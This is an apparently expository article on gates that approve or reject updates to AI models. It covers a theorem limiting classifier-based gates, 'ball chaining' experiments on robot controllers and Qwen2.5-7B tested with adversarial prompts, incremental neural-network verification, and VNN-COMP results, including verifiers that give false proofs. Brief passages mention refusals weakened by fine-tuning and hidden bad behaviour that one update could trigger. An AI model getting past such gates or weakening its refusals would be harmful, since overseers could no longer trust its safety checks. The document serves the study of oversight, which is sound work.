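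$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \mathrm{TPR}_n = \infty.$$

The first condition keeps the expected number of false acceptances finite, and the second ensures that approvals continue. Scrivens calls the second sum "utility", but it counts safe changes whether or not they improve anything.

The main theorem concerns gates that accept or reject candidates based on measurements $x$, such as statistics of their parameters. Let $P^+$ be the distribution of these measurements among safe candidates and $P^-$ their distribution among unsafe ones. The theorem assumes that any measurements a safe candidate can produce may also come from an unsafe one. If $A$ is the set of measurements that the gate accepts, then it accepts safe candidates at rate $\mathrm{TPR}=P^+(A)$ and unsafe ones at rate $\delta=P^-(A)$.

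Now let $\ell(x)$ be the likelihood ratio, the number of times more common $x$ is among safe candidates than among unsafe ones. Weighting the unsafe distribution by this ratio gives back the safe one, so

$$\mathrm{TPR} = \int_A \ell \, dP^-.$$

Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on the integral of a product, gives for any $\alpha>1$

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le \left(\int_A \ell^{\alpha}\, dP^-\right)^{1/\alpha} \left(\int_A dP^-\right)^{1-1/\alpha}.$$

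The second integral is simply $\delta$. The first can only grow if it runs over all possible measurements instead of just $A$. It then becomes a constant, $C$, that depends on how different safe and unsafe candidates look and not on the gate. Writing $\beta = 1-1/\alpha$ gives

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le C\,\delta^{\beta}.$$

For example, suppose each candidate gets a single score, and the scores of safe and unsafe candidates form two bell curves of equal width whose centres are one standard deviation apart. With $\alpha=3$, the constant $C$ is about 2.72 and $\beta$ is 2/3. If the gate is made to accept unsafe candidates a thousand times less often, the cap on its acceptance rate for safe ones falls by a factor of a hundred.

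Under a power-law schedule, the error rate falls as $\delta_n = c/n^p$ with $p>1$, and the cap on $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ falls as $1/n^{p\beta}$. The sum of these caps over all updates is finite if $p\beta>1$, which holds for a large enough $\alpha$, provided $C$ is still finite at that $\alpha$. In the bell-curve example with $p=2$, the cap falls as $1/n^{4/3}$, so even an endless supply of safe candidates would yield only a finite expected number of approvals, and after some point the gate would approve nothing more.

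The theorem does not cover error rates of $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, which also have a finite sum but fall so slowly that the best classifier can meet both conditions. It also does not apply if the measurements separate safe from unsafe candidates perfectly. It may fail if parameters take only certain discrete values, or if designers restrict updates in advance to a space where safe and unsafe candidates do not overlap.

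### A million updates

For a limited number of updates, the same paper gives an exact ceiling that holds for any schedule. Suppose the gate must handle $N$ updates with a risk budget $B$, the most that its false-acceptance rates may add up to. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no gate does better than one that accepts candidates whose likelihood ratio is above a threshold, and the best plan spends the budget evenly. For bell curves separated by $\Delta$ standard deviations, the expected number of accepted safe candidates is then at most

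$$U^* = N \cdot \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

With a million updates, a budget of 1 and a separation of 1, each update may have an error rate of one in a million. Since $\Phi^{-1}(10^{-6}) \approx -4.753$, the acceptance rate for safe candidates is $\Phi(-3.753) \approx 0.0000872$, or about 87 acceptances over a million updates if all the candidates are safe. If half were safe, the count would be about 44. The ceiling for 10,000 updates is 32.7, so a hundred times as many updates allow less than three times as many acceptances. The budget is also lenient, since the gate would accept at least one candidate with a probability of 63% if all million were unsafe.

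*Information-Theoretic Limits* contrasts these 87 acceptances with about 500,000 for a gate that verifies candidates by proof. The second figure comes from assuming that the verifier accepts half of one million candidates. The paper gets this acceptance rate by choosing updates small enough for the verifier.

The classifier's figure depends just as heavily on the separation. With a separation of 5 instead of 1, the same formula allows about 597,000 acceptances, more than the verifier's 500,000. A gate can reach a separation of 5 by combining 25 independent measurements that each separate the groups by one standard deviation. The ceiling therefore limits gates whose evidence about each candidate remains weak.

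Sun and colleagues prove that a gate can avoid this limit by gathering more evidence over time. Their gate tests each new version of an automated data analyst on freshly simulated data and approves it only if an upper bound on its false discovery rate is below a set maximum. The error allowance for update $r$ shrinks as $1/r^2$, a power-law schedule of the kind in Scrivens's theorem, yet versions clearly below the maximum still pass with high probability. The amount of test data needs to grow only with the logarithm of $r$. For example, suppose the maximum is 4.5% and a candidate's true rate is two percentage points lower. At the 0.5% lifetime risk used in their experiments, their formula gives roughly 6,000 simulated datasets per scenario at the first update and 31,000 at the millionth.

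This works only for candidates that pass with some margin, and halving that margin quadruples the data required. It also needs a steady supply of new test cases, which are easier to get from a simulator than from a hospital. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that the resources needed for verification and evaluation limit how well agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools can perform.

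Scrivens derives a much steeper data requirement, growing as $n^{2p}$, for a classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict which candidates are safe. Sun's gate instead runs the candidate itself and measures how often it errs. The safety evaluations that AI companies run on a new model also test the model itself, so the ceiling of 87 does not carry over to them directly. Scrivens nevertheless calls such evaluations the closest practical counterpart to the gates in the theorem.

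### Accepting everything near a safe point

Scrivens's proposed way out is to verify one set of parameters thoroughly and then accept anything close enough to it. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of a robot controller that an expensive check has found safe in a fixed list of situations. The margin $m$ is the smallest distance between the robot's path and any obstacle across those situations. The Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how sensitive the path is: if the parameters move by a distance $d$, no point on the path moves by more than $Ld$. The gate accepts new parameters $\theta$ when

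$$\|\theta-\theta_0\| < r = \frac{m}{L}.$$

The path then shifts by less than $L \cdot m/L = m$, so it cannot reach an obstacle. The accepted parameters form a ball of radius $r$ around the safe point, and each decision takes only one distance calculation. The gate is sound for the listed situations if $L$ is a true upper limit, but it is far from complete because it rejects every safe controller outside the ball.

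When updates approach the edge of the ball, the system runs the computationally intensive check on the best controller found so far, measures a new margin and a new constant, and draws another ball around that controller. Scrivens calls this ball chaining. In principle, the parameters can move any distance this way, as long as each new centre passes the check with some margin left.

The ball's advantage comes from knowing $m$ and $L$, which identify a region free of unsafe candidates. *Information-Theoretic Limits* presents it as an advantage of verification over classification, but the distance test also accepts some candidates and rejects others, so the inequality $\mathrm{TPR} \le C\delta^\beta$ would bind it too if its assumptions held. They do not hold because the ball contains safe candidates and no unsafe ones, so the two groups do not overlap there. Any gate with equally good knowledge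 of such a region would have the same advantage, including methods that certify boxes of parameters instead of balls.

### The controller experiments

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested both approaches on a 240-parameter neural network that steers a simulated robot around three circular obstacles. To produce each candidate for the classifiers, Scrivens added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every parameter of a controller. About 19% of such changes to a safe controller left it safe.

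None of the 18 classifier gates worked well. One small network, trained once on 200 labelled examples, accepted 37% of unsafe candidates and 42% of safe ones over 500 updates. When Scrivens retrained the same design every 50 updates, the rates fell to 2% and 1%, and the gate rejected everything after the 42nd update. A third gate, combining a learned boundary with a formula for distance from danger, accepted 9% of unsafe candidates and 5% of safe ones. The other 15 each learned from 1,000 examples, using the raw parameters, 13 summary statistics or both. A deep network that classified all its training examples correctly did little better on new candidates, with acceptance rates that summed over the run to 52 for unsafe candidates and 66 for safe ones.

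The pattern was similar in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with controllers of 496 to 1,824 parameters for a jointed arm, a swimmer and a running robot. Safe and unsafe candidates were only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations apart. For the running robot, all five classifiers accepted unsafe candidates more readily than safe ones. "Unsafe" in these tasks meant the average reward fell below a threshold, so the classifiers were predicting poor performance, not physical harm.

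These results show that the classifiers could barely tell the candidates apart, but they are weak evidence for the theorem. A run of 500 updates cannot show whether a sum over infinitely many updates is finite. Also, any gate with a constant error rate above zero automatically fails the first condition, because that rate summed over infinitely many updates is infinite. For that reason, Scrivens counted the best classifier in a synthetic test with a separation of 2 as a failure, although it accepted 86% of safe candidates and 18.5% of unsafe ones.

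For the ball, Scrivens searched 5,000 random controllers for the one with the largest margin, 0.326. Scrivens then multiplied the largest sensitivity found in 300 trial changes by 2.5 for safety, which gave $L=44.57$ and a radius of $0.326/44.57 = 0.0073$. All 200 controllers sampled from inside the ball were safe. In a run of 500 updates, the gate accepted every one, with no false acceptances. Each decision took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for the full check.

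However, the classifiers and the ball were tested on different candidates. Noise of 0.01 on each of 240 parameters moves the controller by about $0.01\sqrt{240} = 0.155$, which is about 21 times the radius of the ball. Scrivens puts the chance that such a candidate lands inside the ball at less than one in a million, and the geometry of 240 dimensions makes it far smaller still. In a separate comparison with methods from safe reinforcement learning, the ball accepted no candidates at this step size. Two of the other methods, when allowed to run the full check, accepted some safe candidates and no unsafe ones.

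Scrivens got 500 acceptances out of 500 by making the noise 30 times smaller, which gives a typical step of 0.005. Nearly all such steps fall inside the ball, and if its radius is correct, every candidate inside it is safe. A gate that accepted everything would then have had the same perfect record. According to the theory paper, no gate is needed when every possible change is safe. A fair test would give both gates the same mixture of candidates and compare how much the controller improves, because a count of acceptances gives tiny and large steps equal weight.

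In a different ball with a radius of about 0.04, and with steps chosen to raise performance instead of random ones, the controller gained only 2.95% on average over five runs before it neared the ball's edge. A chain of ten balls raised the gain to 10.4%. Over the chain that Scrivens describes in detail, the margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050.

Chaining did better on the jointed arm, where the average reward rose by 4.31 and the balls grew along the way. Safety there meant keeping the reward above a floor, so a better controller tended to have a wider safety margin. After Scrivens added obstacles to the arm's workspace, higher reward no longer went with a wider margin. In the example run, the radius fell from 0.084 to 0.005 over ten balls, and the reward hardly improved after the sixth.

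Whether the ball is sound depends on $L$, and the radius of 0.0073 was calculated from an estimate of $L$. The largest sensitivity in a sample can be lower than the true maximum, so Scrivens multiplied it by 2.5. The main direct evidence is therefore the 200 safe samples, which are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5% at 95% confidence, because $0.985^{200} \approx 0.049$. At that rate, errors would add up over hundreds of updates just as they do for a classifier. In the arm task with obstacles, one of five runs produced 6 false acceptances in 400 checks. A sound gate produces none, so some estimate in that run must have been wrong.

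Scrivens also calculated $L$ analytically for controllers with 84 to 17,408 parameters, and describes the guarantee in those cases as unconditional. The resulting ball is much smaller, however. For a 240-parameter controller, the analytical radius was 0.0021, about a twelfth of the radius estimated by sampling. For 17,408 parameters, it was 0.00003.

### From robot controllers to language models

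$L$ is harder to calculate for larger models. The theory paper derives a formula for transformers, the type of network behind language models, but for a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula allows only two or three training steps inside the ball. Both papers therefore use estimated constants for their language-model tests.

The first test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value. All 50 sampled versions inside the ball were safe. Of the 100 sampled outside it, 92 were also safe, so the boundary excluded far more safe versions than unsafe ones.

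The larger test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7.6 billion parameters, fine-tuned for 200 steps by adjusting about 1.26 million added parameters. The safety check was a set of 10 adversarial prompts. Of the 200 steps, 158 stayed inside the current ball and were accepted without running the check. The other 42 were checked, passed, and became the centres of new balls. By the end, the model had moved 234 times the radius of a single ball, and the prompts had revealed no violation.

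When Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack, the ball accepted 151 steps, almost as many as before. Of the 49 steps checked with the prompts, 20 failed. The final model scored 0.98, or one failed prompt in 50, and counted as unsafe. Scrivens takes the similar acceptance rates as a sign that the mechanism works with any safety check. But the ball is supposed to depend on the check, because its radius is the margin divided by $L$, and a model about to fail a stricter check has little margin left.

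The margin is the experiment's weak point. For the robot, it was a distance to an obstacle, in the same units as the movement that $L$ limits. For Qwen, Scrivens set it to 1.0, which appears to be the share of prompts passed. A very small change in the parameters can turn a refusal into compliance, so a perfect score does not show how far the model is from failure. The paper also reports that the ball avoided 7,550 prompt evaluations in the second run, or 50 prompts for each of 151 accepted steps. Those were the tests that could have shown whether the 151 versions were safe.

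## Proving a property of a network and proving it again after an update

Scrivens's ball saves time by skipping the check on small updates, but its guarantee depends on an estimate of how sensitive the system is. A gate can instead prove the property for every candidate. Programs called verifiers do this for neural networks, and some use the incumbent's proof to speed up the candidate's.

### Bounding every output at once

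A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through an activation function, usually repeating these steps many times. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$.

A verifier can cover infinitely many inputs at once by doing this arithmetic on intervals instead of single numbers. If $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ lies between $\mathrm{ReLU}(l)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$. If $a$ lies in $[a_1,a_2]$ and $b$ in $[b_1,b_2]$, then $a-b$ lies in $[a_1-b_2,\;a_2-b_1]$. Interval propagation applies rules like these layer by layer until it reaches the output.

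Take a tiny network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1, and the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

The specification is that $y$ never exceeds 0.5. The first row of the table shows the result of applying the interval rules to the whole range of inputs, and the other two rows show the results for each half.

| Inputs $x$ | $2x-1$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | Output $y$ |
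|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −1 to 0.5 |

On the whole range, the verifier can show only that $y \le 1$, which is not enough. The true maximum is 0. The bound is too high because it combines the largest value of the first term, at $x=1$, with the smallest value of the second, at $x=0$, and no single input produces both.

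Splitting the range at 0.5 removes much of this error. The output is at most 0 on the left half and at most 0.5 on the right half, so the property holds everywhere. This is a simple example of branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound for a set of inputs and is finished with that set if the bound proves the property. Otherwise, it looks for a real input in the set that breaks the property. If it finds none, it splits the set and repeats these steps on each part.

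Interval bounds can be too wide but never too narrow, so a gate that accepts a network only after finishing a proof is sound. For ReLU networks, branch and bound can also be complete if it has unlimited time. Many verifiers split on the state of a ReLU unit instead of the input, treating "the unit outputs zero" and "the unit passes its input through" as separate cases. With $k$ undecided units, there can be up to $2^k$ combinations to check, so the search can take an enormous amount of time. A practical gate therefore needs a time limit, and it has to reject candidates whose proofs don't finish, including some that meet the specification.

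Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. Many modern verifiers bound each ReLU with straight lines, which keep track of how its value depends on the input. Between $z=-1$ and $z=1$, ReLU never rises above the line $(z+1)/2$. Substituting $z=2x-1$ gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)\le x$, and therefore

$$y \le x - x = 0.$$

This is the exact maximum, found without any splits. In larger networks the lines also lose precision from layer to layer, so verifiers usually combine them with branch and bound.

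### When the weight changes

Suppose retraining changes the weight 2 to 2.2. The old proof doesn't apply to the new network, but its split is still a sensible place to start. On the left half, $2.2x-1$ now runs from −1 to 0.1, so $y\le 0.1$. On the right half it runs from 0.1 to 1.2, and the bound becomes $1.2-0.5=0.7$, which is too high.

One more split, at 0.75, completes the proof. Between 0.5 and 0.75 the output is at most $0.65-0.5=0.15$, and between 0.75 and 1 it is at most $1.2-0.75=0.45$. The updated network's true maximum is 0.2, so it met the specification all along, but the earlier bound was too loose to prove it.

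A verifier that starts from scratch calculates five bounds here: one for the whole range, two for the halves and two for the quarters on the right. If it starts from the old split, it doesn't need to calculate the first. The savings are much larger for a tree with hundreds of splits, because the verifier can skip every intermediate set on which the bound failed last time.

The saving also depends on how much slack the old proof had. In the example it had none on the right half, where the bound was exactly 0.5, so any increase in the weight would have forced another split. If the weight had fallen to 1.9 instead, both halves would have passed without further splitting, with bounds of 0 and 0.4.

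Reusing the split does not weaken the guarantee, because the two halves still cover every input and the verifier computes new bounds on both with the new weights. A poor split for the new network makes the proof take longer but cannot make it wrong.

### Reusing a search on a changed network

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool based on this idea. IVAN records the proof for the incumbent network as a tree, in which each branching point marks a ReLU unit that the verifier split on. The tree contains no weights, so it fits any network with the same layout.

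Besides restarting from the ends of the old branches, IVAN measures how much each split improved the bound, removes splits that helped little, and favours the useful ones when it needs new splits. In the paper's small worked example, a proof from scratch takes nine bound calculations, reusing the whole tree takes five, and reusing the pruned tree takes three.

The main experiments changed networks by quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer bits so that a network runs faster. The robustness properties required that small changes to the pixels of a given image not change its label. On classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs, IVAN was on average (geometric mean) 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch. On ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, it was 3.8 times as fast. In one case, pruning cut the tree from 345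 nodes to 28 and the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

Larger changes to the network reduced the speed-up. For all five image classifiers, it was smaller after rounding the weights to 8 bits than to 16 bits. For the deepest classifier, it fell from 3.21 times to 1.25 times. Reusing the old tree without pruning was sometimes slower than starting a fresh proof, and on one network with 8-bit weights it ran at only three quarters of the speed. Easy properties also tended to take slightly longer with IVAN, but they accounted for little of the total time.

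These results are encouraging for a gate on compressed versions of a model. They are weaker evidence about retraining, which can change the weights much more than rounding does. A developer could still try to reuse the earlier proof for every candidate, since the worst outcome is wasted time.

Ugare and colleagues also calculated when an old tree needs no further splits, for updates that change only the last layer. Let the matrix $E$ hold the changes to that layer's weights, and let $\|E\|$ be the square root of the sum of their squares. The property says that a weighted sum of the outputs, with weights $c$, must not fall below zero. The old tree is enough if

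$$\|E\| \le \frac{m}{\|c\|\,\eta},$$

where $m$ is the lowest value that the old proof allows for the weighted sum, and $\eta$ is the largest possible size of the signal entering the last layer. For example, if the property compares two class scores, then $\|c\|=\sqrt2$. With $m=0.2$ and $\eta=10$, the old tree covers any change up to about 0.014. Like the radius of Scrivens's ball, this limit is a margin divided by a sensitivity, but here the verifier computes both numbers instead of estimating them from samples.

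Two years earlier, Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, considered systems that change while they run, such as a network that adapts its predictions to a particular driver's habits. Proving safety in advance for every possible future version would be intractable, so they proposed verifying only the current version on the current inputs, at every time step, before anything acts on the output.

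This requires very fast proofs, and Wei and Liu found three ways to save work. The first keeps the old splits until their bounds become too loose, then rebuilds them. The second computes how much change a proof can tolerate, so the verifier can skip the calculation while changes stay below that amount. The third reuses the results for unchanged layers. If an update affects only the last layer, for instance, the bounds on the earlier layers remain valid.

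The same methods apply when the set of inputs changes and the network stays the same, as with successive frames of a video. If the new set lies inside one that the verifier has already covered, the old result stands. Wei and Liu report speed-ups of up to 100 times, though this maximum does not show how much a typical update would gain. If the property fails, the system has to stop until someone repairs the network, and Wei and Liu left repair to future work. An operator could instead return to an earlier verified version, provided that its proof covers the current inputs.

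### What does not carry over

Some of what a verifier learns in an old proof no longer holds after the weights change. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) recorded combinations of ReLU states that the verifier had found to be impossible. For example, if no permitted input can switch on unit 3 while unit 8 is off, a later search can skip every case with that combination. Their method made verification up to 1.9 times as fast on tasks that involve many related queries about one network, such as finding how much an image can be disturbed before its label changes.

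Reusing learned conflicts has been proved sound if the network stays the same and the later question adds no allowed inputs and no outputs that count as bad. For example, a conflict learned on all inputs between 0 and 1 then still holds for inputs between 0.2 and 0.6.

An update breaks this argument. In the tiny network, the first unit cannot be active when $x$ is below 0.5 if the weight is 2, but once the weight becomes 2.2, the unit is active at $x=0.48$, because $2.2\times0.48-1=0.056$. A verifier that kept the old rule would ignore this input and could miss a violation. The verifier can safely start from an old split, but it would have to prove an old conflict again before relying on it.

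Another form of reuse stores an intermediate result, called a template. A template is a set of values at some layer from which the verifier has already shown that the rest of the network behaves correctly. When a new question produces values inside the template, the proof can stop at that layer. For *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied when this pays off. In simplified form, their model of the speed-up is

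$$S=\frac{1}{1+h-\rho\,\frac{L-k}{L}},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $k$ is the layer with the template, $\rho$ is the share of questions that fall inside it, and $h$ is the cost of making and checking templates as a fraction of the normal verification time. Take a network with seven layers, a template at the second layer and a cost of 10%. If the template covers 80% of the questions, verification is about 1.9 times as fast. If it covers only 10%, verification is about 3% slower than without templates.

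A wide template covers more questions, but it leaves more ReLU units undecided, and the bounds on later layers may become too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues found that this trade-off varied greatly with the network and how it was trained. Their tool first tries a small sample of questions and skips templates where they are unlikely to help. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method. Here too the questions concerned a single network, although earlier researchers had also reused templates on quantized copies.

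*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a different kind of proof for updated networks. A supplier who has fine-tuned a trusted model proves, without revealing the parameters, that the new version differs from the original only in a permitted way. The limit can apply to the total size of the change, the number of parameters changed, or the rank of the change, which measures how complex its structure is. A buyer could use this to detect a supplier who claims to have made a small adjustment but has replaced much of the model.

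Such a proof covers the form of the update, not the model's behaviour, so it would not have revealed the weakened refusals that Cao and colleagues found after brief, lightweight training on harmless examples.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is the best public record of what verifiers can do. The organizers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. Each task combines a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool has to prove the property or find a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven ranked tools and 16 sets of tasks in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 sets.

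A tool called α,β-CROWN won both times. It runs on a graphics processor and combines linear bounds with branch and bound. In the 2026 main track, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the tasks came from a single set with very small networks, so results on individual sets are more informative than the overall total.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per task | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
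|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

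The original proofs for the collision-advice networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 tasks within the limit of about two minutes per task.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of a classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 62% of the properties of transformers about two thousand times smaller. Some of the large classifier's properties involved changes to a single pixel, which leave most of the network's calculations almost fixed. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. These transformers had already been simplified to make verification easier, with fewer layers and a replacement for one standard component, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

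The percentages also depend on how the organizers and contributors chose the tasks. The transformer set left out images that a simple verifier could handle and most images with a known counterexample. The remaining tasks were deliberately hard, so the 62% does not show how often a proof would succeed on ordinary images.

Most of the image properties are local, meaning they cover small changes around one chosen picture and don't cover other pictures. The collision-advice properties are more useful to a gate because they cover whole ranges of distances, speeds and angles. Some tasks require monotonicity, which means that raising an input must never lower the output, as in the hospital's triage rule. One set of tasks, for networks that estimate the size of database results or choose video quality, included such rules for models of up to 37 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 tasks in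 that set.

The 2026 contest also introduced a format that can describe properties of several networks at once. A developer could use it to require that a candidate network's output stay within a fixed amount of the current network's for every input in a given range. This requirement would suit an update meant to preserve existing behaviour, such as compression.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. One contributor trained image classifiers so that small pixel changes would provably not alter their labels. At the smaller of two disturbance sizes, one of these networks labelled 84% of test images correctly and had a proof of this stability for 66%. At a disturbance four times as large, a network with the same design labelled 57% correctly and had a proof for 35%. The verifier α,β-CROWN left 5% of 60,000 such tasks undecided, even when allowed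 up to 1,000 seconds per image.

### When the verifier is wrong

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. The verification contest gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so one wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. In the main track of 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer. NeuralSAT, which ranked fourth, gave 94, nnenum gave 58 and α,β-CROWN gave one.

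These counts mix errors that have opposite effects on a gate. If a tool reports that a property is proved when a counterexample exists, the gate wrongly accepts the candidate. If it reports a violation without a valid counterexample, the gate may reject a good candidate. Agate, a newcomer, had 955 errors, and its developer traced invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them. Such a bug would be a nuisance in a gate, but it would not let an unsafe model through.

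False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples, which anyone can expose by running the network on them. Tools in the contest don't have to provide comparable evidence when they answer that a property holds. That answer counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

On the transformer tasks, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. ACT may have found a better method, but the set contained hardly any tasks with known counterexamples, so false proofs would probably have gone unnoticed, as the team that supplied the set warns. Another entrant, SobolBox, samples a network's outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer states that these answers are not sound, yet the tool earned full marks on two sets of tasks.

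The organizers know the answers to some tasks in advance. One set encodes logic puzzles with known solutions as networks, and another contains counterexamples hidden where the usual searches rarely find them. The developers of α,β-CROWN supplied the second set, and their tool made its only error on it. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. This would greatly help a gate, because its owner would have to trust only a small checker instead of a large and fast-changing verifier.

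Independent checking also matters because AI now writes verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to build Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in the 2026 contest. It settled 3,108 tasks in the main track with no recorded errors, but the contest would not have exposed every false proof.

Even a correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one in use, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round the result of every operation. When an output is close to the limit set by a property, the order of the additions can decide whether the input counts as a violation. The organizers now test every counterexample with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks, which makes the verdicts repeatable but does not show what happens on other hardware. An owner who proves a property should leave a margin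 larger than the possible rounding error, or use a verifier that accounts for rounding.

### The distance to a language model

The largest network in the contest has 138 million parameters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Scrivens used to test the ball, has about 55 times as many and is still small by 2026 standards.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bounding methods to the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to test whether a small disturbance of the input could change the next token (the word or part of a word that the model produces). GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, and treating all of them exactly would have taken too much computation, so the method uses an approximation and multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor.

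Random trials and deliberate attacks exposed some false certificates with a factor of 1.5. With a factor of 2, they exposed none in 150 tests on GPT-2, but the share of cases certified at one disturbance size fell from 54% to 40%. Because trials determined the factor, the result is strong test evidence but not a proof for every input in the set.

The disturbances were also tiny changes to the numbers that represent words inside the model, not changes to the words themselves. Replacing "child" with "infant" may change those numbers by more than the disturbances did. A useful safety property would have to cover many phrasings and answers of hundreds of tokens, in which every token affects the next. It would also need a formula for what counts as a harmful answer, which nobody has.

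A more practical approach is to verify a small component that works alongside a large model. The sentence classifiers in the contest are examples. One of them recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box containing the resulting points, and asked for a proof that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly.

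α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these tasks, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. In 61% of the boxes, then, some point got the wrong label. That point may not correspond to any real sentence, so the result may overstate the danger. But a proof for a box can also give false comfort, because a new rewording may land outside it. The proof covers the small classifier and not the language model that produces the 30 numbers. If an update changes that language model, the same sentences will land in different places, and the boxes will have to be drawn again even though the classifier itself has not changed.

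### From a network to the world

A property of a network's outputs is seldom its owner's ultimate goal. An airline wants to prevent collisions, but the proof shows only that a network gives certain advice for certain readings. Preventing a collision also depends on the sensors, the pilots and the other aircraft.

Some tasks in VNN-COMP also include a model of the surroundings. In one, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. No formula describes every image the camera might record, so the researchers trained a second network to generate images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for other variations in the scene. They joined the two networks and verified the combination. In another set of tasks, a controller must keep a simulated drone stable, and a small network trained to imitate the drone's motion replaces the physics. α,β-CROWN settled all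 80 drone tasks, proving 68 and refuting 12.

These proofs concern the drone's movement as well as the network's outputs, but they hold only for the mathematical model of the drone. If a real drone carries a heavier battery than the one in the model, the proof does not cover it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes to extend this approach to much more capable systems. Its design combines a world model, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI system meets the specification in the world model. The main argument for this design is that an advanced system may act in many situations that nobody has tested. A world model also puts the assumptions in writing, where experts can dispute them. If the system keeps changing, the same world model and specification can be reused for each new candidate.

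Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. The dangers that people fear most, such as engineered diseases, involve biology that nobody can model in enough detail, and even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody could collect. He concludes that strong guarantees about such threats are out of reach.

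Supporters of the approach can reply that a world model can allow a range of outcomes instead of predicting exactly what will happen, and the proof then holds as long as reality stays within that range. The drone model could permit any battery weight between two limits and any wind up to a certain speed. The guarantee can also be probabilistic, and a monitor can hand control to a simpler system when events leave the modelled range.

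This reply works better for machines with a limited task and well-understood physics than for general-purpose systems. Engineers know which forces act on a drone and can measure how large they get. Wider ranges make the proof harder, and if they are wide enough, no controller can meet the specification. For a chatbot that talks to millions of people, the range would have to include everything they might do with its answers. A model that allowed for all of that would rule out almost any useful answer, and a narrower one would leave out the cases that worry Dickson. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding work on the approach in 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as director.

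The world model would also need updates. New drone parts, new airspace rules or new measurements can make it wrong, and after each correction the controller needs a new proof, even if none of its weights have changed. The old splits may speed up that proof as well, but someone first has to notice that the world model is wrong.

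## Certifying in advance a range of safe updates

A verifier that proves a property of one network has to run again after every update. The alternative is to prove once that every model in some region of parameter values meets the specification, then keep all later training inside that region. No later version then needs its own proof, whatever data it was trained on.

Checking a single model does not show which updates to it would be safe. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a 2026 paper on language models, proves that testing a model's outputs cannot rule out hidden bad behaviour that one harmless update would trigger.

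### A box around two weights

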